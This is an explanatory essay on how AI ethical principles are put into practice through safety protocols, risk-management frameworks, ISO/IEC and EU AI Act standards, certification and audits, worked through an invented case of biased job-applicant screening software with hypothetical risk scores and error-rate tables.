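# How safety protocols, risk-management frameworks and standards support ethical principles in AI development

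## What are ethical principles, safety protocols, risk frameworks and standards?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish ethical principles, which are general statements of what a developer should respect or bring about, such as fairness, privacy or avoiding harm. Many also use more practical documents. A safety protocol is a written procedure that a developer commits to following, with tests, thresholds, safeguards, conditions for stopping and a plan for incidents. Risk management is the ongoing work of finding, estimating, judging, reducing and monitoring risks over a system's life, and a risk-management framework sets out how an organisation should do it. A standard is a document of requirements or guidance set by a recognised body. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory.

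Developers and regulators hope that safety protocols, risk frameworks and standards will help people apply ethical principles in their daily work. Each kind of document specifies some things and leaves others open, which is easiest to see in a single case.

### One concern in four documents

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants. The software scores each application by comparing it with those of people the client has hired, then passes the top-scoring fifth to a recruiter. If the client used to hire mostly men, the software may learn to give women lower scores.

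A company's website might state the principle "We treat every applicant fairly." All the staff can agree with this, but engineers can't tell from it whether the company's software is ready for release.

The safety protocol sets a numerical threshold for the concern. For example, before each release, the test team runs the software on 10,000 old applications and compares the percentage of women it passes on with the percentage of men. If the women's rate is less than 90% of the men's, the release stops, and only the head of product can restart it, in writing. An outsider with access to the records could check whether the team followed the protocol. Developers of the most capable AI models have safety protocols called frontier safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

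The company also keeps a risk register, a table of what could go wrong. One row lists an event (the software scores applicants with career breaks lower), a harm (qualified women miss interviews), an estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is, a control (engineers delete employment gaps from the input) and the person responsible. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the control. A careful company writes the rules for that decision, called risk acceptability criteria, before it knows how large the residual risk is.

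The contents of the row depend on how the company defines "risk". In product safety, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the harm here is to the applicant. ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company using that definition could list only a lawsuit and bad press in the row, leaving out the harm to the applicant.

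ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Its control A.5.4 addresses the same concern less directly. Cyberday's *A.5.4*, a compliance vendor's guide, paraphrases the control as requiring an organisation to evaluate and record the foreseeable effects of its system on individuals and identifiable groups, from the first idea to retirement. This record, called an impact assessment, should cover people's legal position and life opportunities, according to RiskProfs, a blog on risk management, so a missed interview clearly belongs in it. But the control sets no threshold like the nine tenths. A company that found women passing at half the rate of men, recorded it and decided to accept it would probably have more trouble with the law than with this control.

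### The principles governments have agreed on

Governments also write principles. In May 2019, ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy members, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD updated the text's definition of an AI system in 2023 and made wider revisions in 2024. The Recommendation sets out five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. These apply to "AI actors", a term that covers both the employer who uses the screening software and the company that sells it.

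Under the OECD's safety principle, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Since 2024 the principle has also covered the means to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. What the principle requires depends heavily on the meaning of "unreasonable". The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, refers readers to consumer protection laws, which already identify unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to determine how far those laws apply to AI. Such laws offer little help to job applicants, who are not consumers and would have to rely on discrimination law instead.

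Under the OECD recommendation, AI actors should also apply "a systematic risk management approach" to every phase of a system's life. Until 2024 this was part of the safety principle. The 2024 revision moved it to the accountability principle, which makes AI actors answerable for respecting all the other principles. The listed risks now range from harmful bias and privacy to labour and intellectual property rights, so risk management is a method for achieving fairness as much as safety. OECD recommendations are political commitments, not law, and the governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to follow them.

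UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, has a much larger membership than the OECD. All 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) at the General Conference in Paris, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. Many of the Recommendation's principles overlap with the OECD's, including safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, and privacy, but proportionality has no real OECD counterpart. According to the short version, UNESCO's *Ten core principles in a human-rights centred approach to the Ethics of AI*, the use of AI "must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim", and risk assessment should be used to prevent harms that may result. This raises the question of whether the screening company's client needs software to rank applicants at all,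 which neither the company's protocol nor its risk register addresses.

### How far the lists agree

Dozens of other lists of principles were in circulation by 2019. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI and sorted their contents under eleven headings. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Every other principle appeared in fewer than half of the documents, including dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. Private companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

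The issuers agree less on the details of these principles. Some treat justice as removing unwanted bias, others as a right to appeal against a decision and obtain redress, and others as fair access to AI and its benefits. Private companies refer to discrimination significantly less than to fairness and bias. On transparency, the issuers differ over whether to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, while technical solutions come mostly from the private sector. Few documents define responsibility, and the documents differ over who should bear it, naming developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry", among others.

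Jobin and colleagues also found that the guidelines didn't make clear which principle should come first when two conflict. For example, bigger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they conflict with giving people more control over their data. The screening company would immediately face a similar problem, because it needs to know which applicants are women to run its test.

The counts are good evidence that the same words recur, but much weaker evidence that the people using them want the same thing, which Jobin and colleagues do not claim. The headings are broad, so a document counts towards non-maleficence if it mentions security or prevention, and towards justice if it mentions consistency or accessibility. It is also hard to tell from a mention how seriously the issuer took the idea, and the survey predates the spread of generative AI.

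Safety is itself an ethical principle. The OECD and UNESCO both list it, and Jobin and colleagues classed it under non-maleficence in their survey of guidelines. A safety protocol therefore serves one principle directly, but it serves the others only when its writers treat a breach of fairness or privacy as a harm to prevent. They could often do so, since the surveyed guidelines interpreted harm mainly as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm. But the choice is theirs, and a protocol that covers only injury would not require a test of software that screens applicants, because such software injures nobody. Other principles are harder to treat as harms, even under a broad definition. The OECD asks that people adversely affected by a system have the information to challenge its output. A rejected applicant either has that information or does not, so estimating a probability and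 a severity adds little.

### "Shall", "should" and two kinds of standard

The OECD calls its recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and UNESCO New Zealand describes UNESCO's in similar terms. In engineering and trade, "standard" usually has a narrower meaning, a document that a body such as ISO drafts by fixed rules. Those rules use "shall" for requirements, which a company must meet to claim that it follows the standard, and "should" for recommendations. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2004), "should" means that one option among several is particularly suitable, or that a course of action is preferable but not necessarily compulsory. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards, follows the same convention, and its *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* rules out "must" as a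 way of stating a requirement.

The OECD principles use "should" throughout, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation "shall assess and document the potential societal impacts" of its systems, as worded in Aviso Consultancy's *Assessing societal impacts of AI systems*. An auditor can find a company in breach of this requirement, but not of a recommendation. The distinction may be less clear in court. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German workplace safety body, warned standards committees that judges and business partners could still expect a company to have known and followed content that is not strictly a requirement.

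Standards also differ in what they apply to. A product standard sets what a product must do or withstand. For the screening software, it might set a method for measuring the gap between women and men and the largest gap allowed. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its policies, roles, records and reviews. The best-known example is ISO 9001, on quality. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, explains that ISO 9001's requirements apply to the management system, not to products, and that a certificate does not imply that a product is superior or that the product itself has been certified. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management system standard.

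ISO divides its management system standards into Type A, which contain requirements, and Type B, which contain only guidance. Only standards with requirements can lead to a certificate, according to ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* ISO/IEC 42001 is Type A. A planned ISO/IEC document on societal concerns and ethical considerations is Type B, so companies will not be able to get a certificate for following it. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessments (ISO/IEC, 2025).

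### Audit, certification and accreditation

An audit is a check of evidence against requirements. A company can audit itself (first-party), a customer can audit its supplier (second-party), or an independent body can audit the company (third-party).

After a third-party audit, the independent body can issue a certificate, a written assurance that an organisation, product or service meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so no company can truthfully say that ISO certified it. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

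Certification bodies can themselves be accredited. An accreditation body, usually the national one, formally recognises that a certification body operates according to international standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems, and since 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 has covered those that audit AI management systems. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO advises buyers that a certification body without it may still be reputable.

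If the screening company obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its clients can infer that an auditor found the policies, roles and impact assessments in order, but not that the software advances women and men at similar rates. Checking that requires testing, which determines the characteristics of the product itself. ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists testing separately from certification.

### The bodies behind the documents

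Much of the international work on AI standards happens in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. National standards bodies vote on its drafts, and under ISO/IEC rules, at least 75% of those voting must approve them. The OECD and UNESCO, which issued the two main statements of principle, have liaison status, so they can contribute to drafts but not vote on them. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have the same status.

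Its European counterpart, JTC 21, belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts suitable international standards and writes others to support EU law, policies and values. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité in Luxembourg.

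| Name | Kind of body | Who takes part | Legal force of its documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | International committee of ISO and IEC, created in 2017 | National standards bodies, which vote; liaison organisations, which do not | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European committee, created in 2021 | Experts from business, research, consumer groups and NGOs, who join through national standards bodies | Voluntary, but some can give a presumption of conformity with EU law |
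| IEEE Standards Association | Standards arm of a professional association | Engineers and other volunteers, as individuals or for member organisations | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory |
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | US government institute | Its own staff, with public comment on drafts | Its AI frameworks are voluntary |

Harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, which in the case of AI protects health, safety and fundamental rights (the rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and a fair trial). Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that complies with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission,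 public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system does not conform.

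## Why would an ethical principle need a protocol or a standard?

Developers need most of these committees, documents and audits because accepting a principle isn't enough to act on it. An engineer at the screening company who sincerely wants to treat applicants fairly still has to decide which data to use, how large a gap between women and men to tolerate, and whether to delay a release over that gap. Her manager may be just as sincere and decide differently.

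Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this problem is worse in AI than in medicine. The two fields are comparable because many lists of AI principles closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). In Mittelstadt's view, doctors can work with such principles because they share an aim, have a long professional history, use tested methods and face penalties for negligence. AI developers had none of these advantages in 2019 and still lack some of them in 2026.

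### Four contrasts with medicine

Doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. AI companies have that kind of duty to their shareholders, and the applicants whom the screening software scores are not even its customers. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals must also balance their budgets and that private firms develop many therapies, but replies that strict regulation protects patients from the pursuit of profit. This reply weakens the contrast between medicine and AI. Drug companies resemble AI companies more than doctors do, and they protect patients largely because regulators demand evidence from trials, which is closer to a standard than to a shared moral aim.

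In 2026, private AI companies still have no equivalent of medicine's patient. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whose interests developers write down. Many programmers now use configuration files to guide coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on instruction. The researchers used two language models to sort 40,079 of these files from 8,893 open-source repositories, and found statements matching an ethical principle in 39.4% of the files. In a sample that the researchers read closely, the statements mostly concerned developers, project maintainers and community members. They concerned users of the finished software less often, and society and the environment rarely. Files that direct day-to-day programming would naturally focus on the people doing it, so this is only weak evidence of indifference to everyone else.

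Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history. Mittelstadt found that the ethics codes of their two largest professional associations, the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), were short and theoretical and lacked specific advice. Developers have more written norms today, but ISO/IEC 42001 and the first frontier safety frameworks date only from 2023. Training also seems limited. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey across 20 countries in which few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

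The contrast over methods matters most for standards. Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents that help staff apply a principle to a case. Mittelstadt argues that nobody can deduce a working rule from a principle, because each step between them involves a further moral choice that needs its own justification. Even if everyone agrees on fairness, the screening company still has to justify its 90% threshold.

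Developers now make some of these translations themselves. In the files that Gao and colleagues read, accountability mostly meant rules requiring human approval, and transparency meant instructions to explain the agent's work and report it honestly. Fairness meant accessibility and localisation (adapting software to other languages and regions). These help some users but have little to do with discrimination against job applicants. This supports Mittelstadt's warning that developers will interpret contested ideas as they see fit. Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, so some of the rules may just be good engineering practice. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents obey the rules.

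Accountability has changed the most since 2019, when Mittelstadt pointed out that the ACM and IEEE could do no more than expel members, who could still keep working. The EU has since adopted its AI Act, which treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. *Ethical considerations in Risk management of autonomous and intelligent systems* (Jedličková, 2024) lists risk management, testing, transparency and human oversight among the requirements for such systems. These duties fall on companies and public bodies, while individual developers in most countries still need no licence. Mittelstadt proposed licensing people who build high-risk AI, but also urged a shift from the ethics of individual professionals to that of organisations. The second proposal has held up better, because licensing cannot hold a coding agent accountable.

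### Too few usable methods

Developers need tools to translate principles into practice. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources for such tools and sorted what they found by five ethical principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release. They found the most tools for explaining a model's outputs during testing, probably because that problem looks mathematically tractable, and few for the deployment stage. The screening company's engineers would have found several ways to calculate why an applicant scored badly, but much less help in studying how rejection affected people.

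Most of the tools were also hard to use and came with little guidance. Even where the code was freely available, the documentation was often limited and the work required considerable skill. Yet Morley and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers said they would like practical resources for ethical questions.

A tool can also serve the wrong purpose. Some explanation methods state what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income for someone refused a mortgage. Morley and colleagues point out that a lender whose model rejected a woman because of her gender could give her one of these harmless explanations and never mention the real cause. The tool would work correctly, but the lender would also need a rule about which explanation to give.

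The 2019 review assessed the tools from publications, not by watching developers use them. Five years later, though, Jedličková made a similar complaint about AI ethics frameworks, regulations and standards, saying that they stress risk management but offer little practical guidance on carrying out a risk assessment.

### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

The ACM expects its code of ethics to guide people in computing when they face a moral choice. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, most of the professionals over 40. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical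 standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with the option to open the full text.

Everyone then answered the same 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The topics included collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. The researchers took most of the vignettes from questions that programmers had posted online, and favoured those on which pilot participants had disagreed. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected inspections and lowered emissions only during them.

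The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had the code chose to build the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to build the software, and students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to. The researchers suggest that well-known scandals might influence developers more than a code does. That is plausible, but students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may differ in other ways.

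Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, called the results "disillusioning", and Mittelstadt cited the experiment as showing that the code has little effect on day-to-day decisions. The design can't support a conclusion that broad. It measured what people said they would do in invented situations, after a single exposure to the code and with no manager or deadline. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment shows only that the ACM's text added nothing detectable to that message. It could also easily have missed a modest effect, because by a rough calculation, groups of about 50 professionals are large enough to reliably detect a shift only if the code changes the answers of about a quarter of them.

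McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. According to a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, the mere existence of a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but a code can reduce it when an organisation enforces the code and makes it part of its culture. The ACM experiment tested a code without enforcement or a supporting organisational culture.

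A later experiment was closer to the real work of AI developers. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers build algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from biographical details like those on a job application. The engineers then applied the algorithms to 20,000 new people whose test results the researchers knew. One group received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often does, and a second received data without this flaw. The other two groups received the flawed data with either a reminder that algorithms can be biased, or the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the missing people.

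Better data reduced bias the most, partly because engineers who had it put in more effort. The reminder did little to reduce bias, but it made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and that group's algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. About four-fifths of the participants were attending a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework, so the effects may differ in size at companies. Still, the study measured what people built, which is much better evidence than stated intentions.

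### What a protocol or standard should add

A protocol can replace optional advice with a specific duty. The engineers in the bootcamp could ignore the paper on missing data, whereas a protocol could require them to make the correction and show the result before release. Cowgill and colleagues did not test a compulsory step, so we can only infer that one would have worked better. But colleagues can at least check whether someone has carried out a specific duty, which they can't do with "treat every applicant fairly".

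Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. Large teams build AI systems, and Mittelstadt notes that people can rarely trace a problem to one member or one action. McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with management but did not take them to the authorities. Holding the screening company's head of product accountable for restarting a blocked release is slightly artificial, because many people contributed to the result, but it prevents each of them from assuming that someone else approved it.

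Written approvals also give outsiders something to check. According to Mittelstadt, a developer gives up nothing by signing a code with no enforceable obligations, and signing can improve its reputation immediately. A company that must keep test results and approvals takes a greater risk when it makes false claims, provided that someone independent reads the records. For this reason, Jedličková recommends regular external audits and considers internal ones less effective. Whether such checks improve conduct or mostly make it look better is an empirical question.

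Competition creates a problem that even a conscientious company can't solve alone. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of standard by the incentives behind them. Companies adopt a Wi-Fi standard willingly because their devices are more useful when they work with everyone else's. With a pollution standard, each company would prefer that its rivals pay to cut pollution while it keeps polluting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and safety testing can have the same structure.

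Suppose two companies sell screening software, and each earns 40 if both test for bias. If only one tests, the other releases earlier, wins clients and earns 60, while the one that tests earns 20. If neither tests, scandals drive some clients away and each earns 30. Each company therefore earns more by skipping the test, whatever its rival does (60 instead of 40, or 30 instead of 20), even though both earn more when both test than when neither does. A penalty of more than 20 for skipping the test would make testing the more profitable choice. The penalty could be a fine, or the loss of clients who buy only certified software.

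Cihon stresses that a shared standard is not enough without enforcement. The environmental management standard ISO 14001 shows that outside pressure can work to some extent. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries. The process can cost over $100,000 per facility, but companies sought certification because it improved their reputation with regulators and others. Cihon adds that the standard has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems. The pressure is also weaker for work that customers never see, so Cihon doubted that a safety standard for basic AI research would emerge without a concerted effort by researchers. Cihon prefers international standards mainly because governments may compete for AI companies by keeping regulation light, so a national standard could move the problem abroad.

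Finally, a company can write a protocol before it knows what it might lose by following the rule. The screening company chose 90% when no client was waiting. If the women's rate comes out at 84% the day before a large contract begins, the staff will find reasons to accept it, some of them persuasive. The earlier commitment gives a junior tester a ready answer. According to research that McNamara and colleagues summarise, codes benefit employees by letting them think about a problem before it arises and giving them a reason to refuse. However, the commitment is weak if the company can easily change the protocol, which is a problem with protocols that companies write for themselves.

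### Can ethics be written down as a procedure?

Some critics think that this approach misunderstands ethics. On their view, acting well means noticing what matters in a particular situation, and no one can list in advance everything that might matter. A procedure is therefore incomplete, and it also does harm because people who have completed it stop looking. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) makes the related argument that software teams should deliberate about ethical questions, since codes of conduct are, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, "barely able to provide normative orientation". Mittelstadt, who wants binding accountability, shares the worry that people often follow codes as a checklist, and writes that ethics "is not meant to be easy or formulaic".

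A recruiter who reads applications one by one can judge each one individually. The screening company's software applies one scoring method to thousands of people, so the company has already replaced individual judgement with a general rule, whether or not anyone examined that rule. Written procedures are a way to make people examine it.

Procedures can also leave room for judgement. Morley and colleagues compare a speed bump with a speed camera. The bump slows every vehicle, even an ambulance in an emergency, while the camera lets drivers speed for a good reason and accept the fine. The screening company's protocol is like the camera because the head of product can override it in writing. Professional bodies have long seen the need for both rules and ideals. The preamble to ACM and IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* warns that details without aspirations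 "can become legalistic and tedious", and that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty".

The screening company's 90% rule could help or hinder judgement, depending on the case. When the test returns 84%, the rule gives the team time to find out why. They discover that the software marks down applicants with career breaks, and discuss whether a break is relevant to a person's ability to do the job. The threshold can't settle that question, but without it they would probably have released the software before anyone raised the issue.

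Now suppose the test returns 91%. A tester notices that women returning from a career break have almost disappeared from the shortlist, but when she raises it, her manager replies that the software passed. The score was meant to prompt questions, and the manager is using it in place of judgement. The critics are right about this case, and a stricter threshold might not help, since the average could still hide the effect on this group. The company could let any tester stop a release by giving a written reason, whatever the score. This would cause more delays, some of them over concerns that turn out to be mistaken.

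## How does risk management turn a principle into a design requirement?

The tester noticed by chance that women with career breaks had almost vanished from the shortlist. Risk management should find such problems on purpose. A team restates a principle as a harm to particular people, estimates that harm and looks for a change to the product that reduces it. That change becomes a design requirement, such as "the scoring model shall not receive employment dates".

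Article 9 of the AI Act requires this work for high-risk systems such as the screening software. Other parts of the Act use open terms such as "effective" human oversight and "appropriate" data, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that the risk process helps a company determine what these terms mean for its own product. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), a May 2026 draft that European standards bodies wrote to support the Act, describes the process in detail. The draft may still change.

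### Two definitions of risk

The draft uses the product-safety definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, and it counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm alongside injury or damage to health. ISO 31000 instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be positive, negative or both (ISO, 2018). *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns of "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and managing risks to individuals.

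The two definitions can lead to opposite priorities, as an invented case shows. The screening company scores each risk by multiplying likelihood (1 to 5) by seriousness (1 to 5). Its software marks down applicants with career breaks, and a bug makes some rejection emails greet people by the wrong name. Suppose the company scores risks to its own objectives, which are revenue and a good reputation. Rejected applicants almost never learn why they were rejected, so a lawsuit over career breaks is unlikely (1) though serious (4), and the problem scores 4. The emails are certain to end up on social media (5) and will embarrass the company a little (2), so they score 10 and the engineers fix them first. If the company instead scores harm to applicants, the career-break problem scores 20, because it is certain to recur (5) and can keep people from getting a job (4). The wrong name is a certain but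 trivial annoyance (5 times 1), so it scores 5.

The ranking reverses largely because of secrecy. The company is safer when applicants know less about the software, so it gives the career-break problem a lower score. Under the European draft, interference with a right is a harm whether or not the person knows about it.

Under ISO 31000, a company can put other objectives ahead of its reputation. These can include health and safety or environmental goals, according to ISO's risk vocabulary as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on records. A company could add the fair treatment of applicants, but it would also be free to leave that objective out or to drop it when business is poor.

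Developers are likely to encounter both definitions while the European standard is unfinished. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) bases its Article 9 checks partly on ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risks. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, that guide is for use with ISO 31000 and identifies risks by examining AI-related objectives and sources of risk. The steps are similar, so a developer can reuse most of them, but it must change whose losses it counts.

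### Purpose, misuse and hazards

A company starts the analysis with the system's intended purpose. The draft's definition covers what the provider states in its promotional and sales materials, so if the company promises in a brochure that the software "works for any vacancy", it would have to examine the effects on nurses and welders as well as office staff. By this point the company has already made the ethical judgement that it is legitimate to sell software that ranks people by their resemblance to past hires. Neither the process nor the company's risk register has a separate step for asking whether anyone needs the product. Mantelero (2025) makes a related point in *The AI Act*, that the Act departed from a broader approach centred on whether AI is acceptable to society.

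The company must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses it did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. A client might hire the top scorer without reading any applications, or use the same scores to choose staff for redundancy. The company has to judge how much of its clients' conduct it is responsible for, and a narrow reading of "foreseeable" leaves it with fewer risks to address.

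The next step is to identify the characteristics of the system that affect risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points to the level of autonomy, which determines what the system does alone and what needs a person. Software that ranks applicants carries different risks from software that also sends rejections.

The draft then distinguishes hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model that has learned to treat employment gaps as a bad sign. In one risk scenario, a woman who spent three years caring for her father applies for a job with a client. She is in a hazardous situation when the software scores her application, because she is exposed to the hazard. The harm is that she misses an interview she was qualified for. Separating these stages helps engineers see where they could intervene. They could retrain the model, keep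 some applications away from it, or have a recruiter read the ones it scores low.

A team can only list the hazards it thinks of. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements for hiring software into 488 guiding questions. These include whether postcodes, schools or employment gaps could indirectly reveal a protected characteristic, and whether assumptions about "successful" past candidates perpetuate old under-representation. A team with these questions would probably have found the career-break problem before release, but Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the questions in practice.

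The team also has to decide who needs special attention. The draft's definition of a vulnerable group includes people whose livelihood depends on a system's decisions, and it mentions job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability. On that reading, many people applying through the screening software are vulnerable.

### Estimating the harm

In an invented example, the software screens 8,000 qualified applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B in one year. It wrongly rejects 5% of group A (400 people) and 9% of group B (180 people). At group A's rate, it would have wrongly rejected 100 people from group B, 80 fewer.

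Even defining "qualified" requires someone to judge which applicants deserved an interview. If the company relies on recruiters' past decisions, it may build the bias it wants to measure into its test.

The probability of the harm depends on how the company defines the event. The 80 people are 0.8% of all qualified applicants and 4% of those in group B, while the chance of at least one such rejection during the year is close to 100%. All three figures are correct, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that companies could engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation suits them. A company could even collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues favour requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would mean more work for small companies but make a selective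 choice much easier to spot.

Severity is harder to estimate, and according to the draft, it need not be a number. A lost interview usually does more harm to someone who has been out of work for a year than to someone looking for a better job. The company must decide whether its severity scale will reflect that difference or rate every lost interview the same.

### Evaluation and testing

The company evaluates a risk by comparing its estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk. The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Suppose the screening company allows the two groups' rates of wrongful rejection to differ by at most one percentage point. The actual gap is four points, so the software fails this criterion.

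It would have passed under the company's older 90% rule. Applied to qualified applicants, that rule divides group B's 91% pass rate by group A's 95%, which gives about 96%. Both rules are objective in the sense that two testers with the same data would reach the same result, but they reflect different views of how much inequality is tolerable.

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, so the screening company also has a legal duty to commit to a limit early. The draft also covers testing in real-world conditions, which can require participants' informed consent. An applicant who badly needs the job may not feel free to refuse, so the company would have to consider whether her consent is meaningful.

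### The order of controls

The AI Act ranks risk controls in order of preference. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) calls them safety by design, protective measures and information for safety. A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds measures to control the risks it can't eliminate, and gives its clients information and, where appropriate, training.

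To address the career-break problem, the company could redesign the model so that it never receives employment dates. As a protective measure, it could send low-scoring applications with career breaks to a recruiter. It could also print a warning in the manual. This order of preference has an ethical basis, because it places most of the burden on the company that created the hazard. A warning works only if a recruiter with 200 applications remembers it, and the applicant is harmed if the recruiter forgets.

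Managers could disagree about what is "technically feasible", for example if retraining the model might make it slightly less accurate or delay the release by a month. Companies that build on another firm's closed language model can't retrain it themselves, so they will probably rely more on protective measures and warnings. Punzi and colleagues point out that these companies are legally responsible for showing that their systems comply, yet may lack the technical information to do so.

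The screening company chooses the redesign. The principle "We treat every applicant fairly" is now two requirements that an engineer can build and test. The model shall not receive employment dates, and the groups' wrongful rejection rates shall differ by no more than one percentage point.

### What the one-point rule settled

After the redesign, the software wrongly rejects 6% of group B, or 120 people, and still wrongly rejects 5% of group A. The excess in group B falls from 80 people to 20. The software now meets the criterion, although it still wrongly rejects 520 people across both groups.

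Because of the procedure, sixty more qualified people reach a recruiter, the team has a record of what it changed and why, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. But the result depended on the company's decision to limit the gap between the groups rather than, for example, the total number of mistakes. The table compares the original and redesigned software with two other invented versions.

| Version | Group A wrongly rejected | Group B wrongly rejected | Total | Gap | Meets the one-point rule? |
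|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 (5%) | 180 (9%) | 580 | 4 points | No |
| Redesigned | 400 (5%) | 120 (6%) | 520 | 1 point | Yes |
| Worse for group A | 640 (8%) | 180 (9%) | 820 | 1 point | Yes |
| Better for group A | 320 (4%) | 180 (9%) | 500 | 5 points | No |

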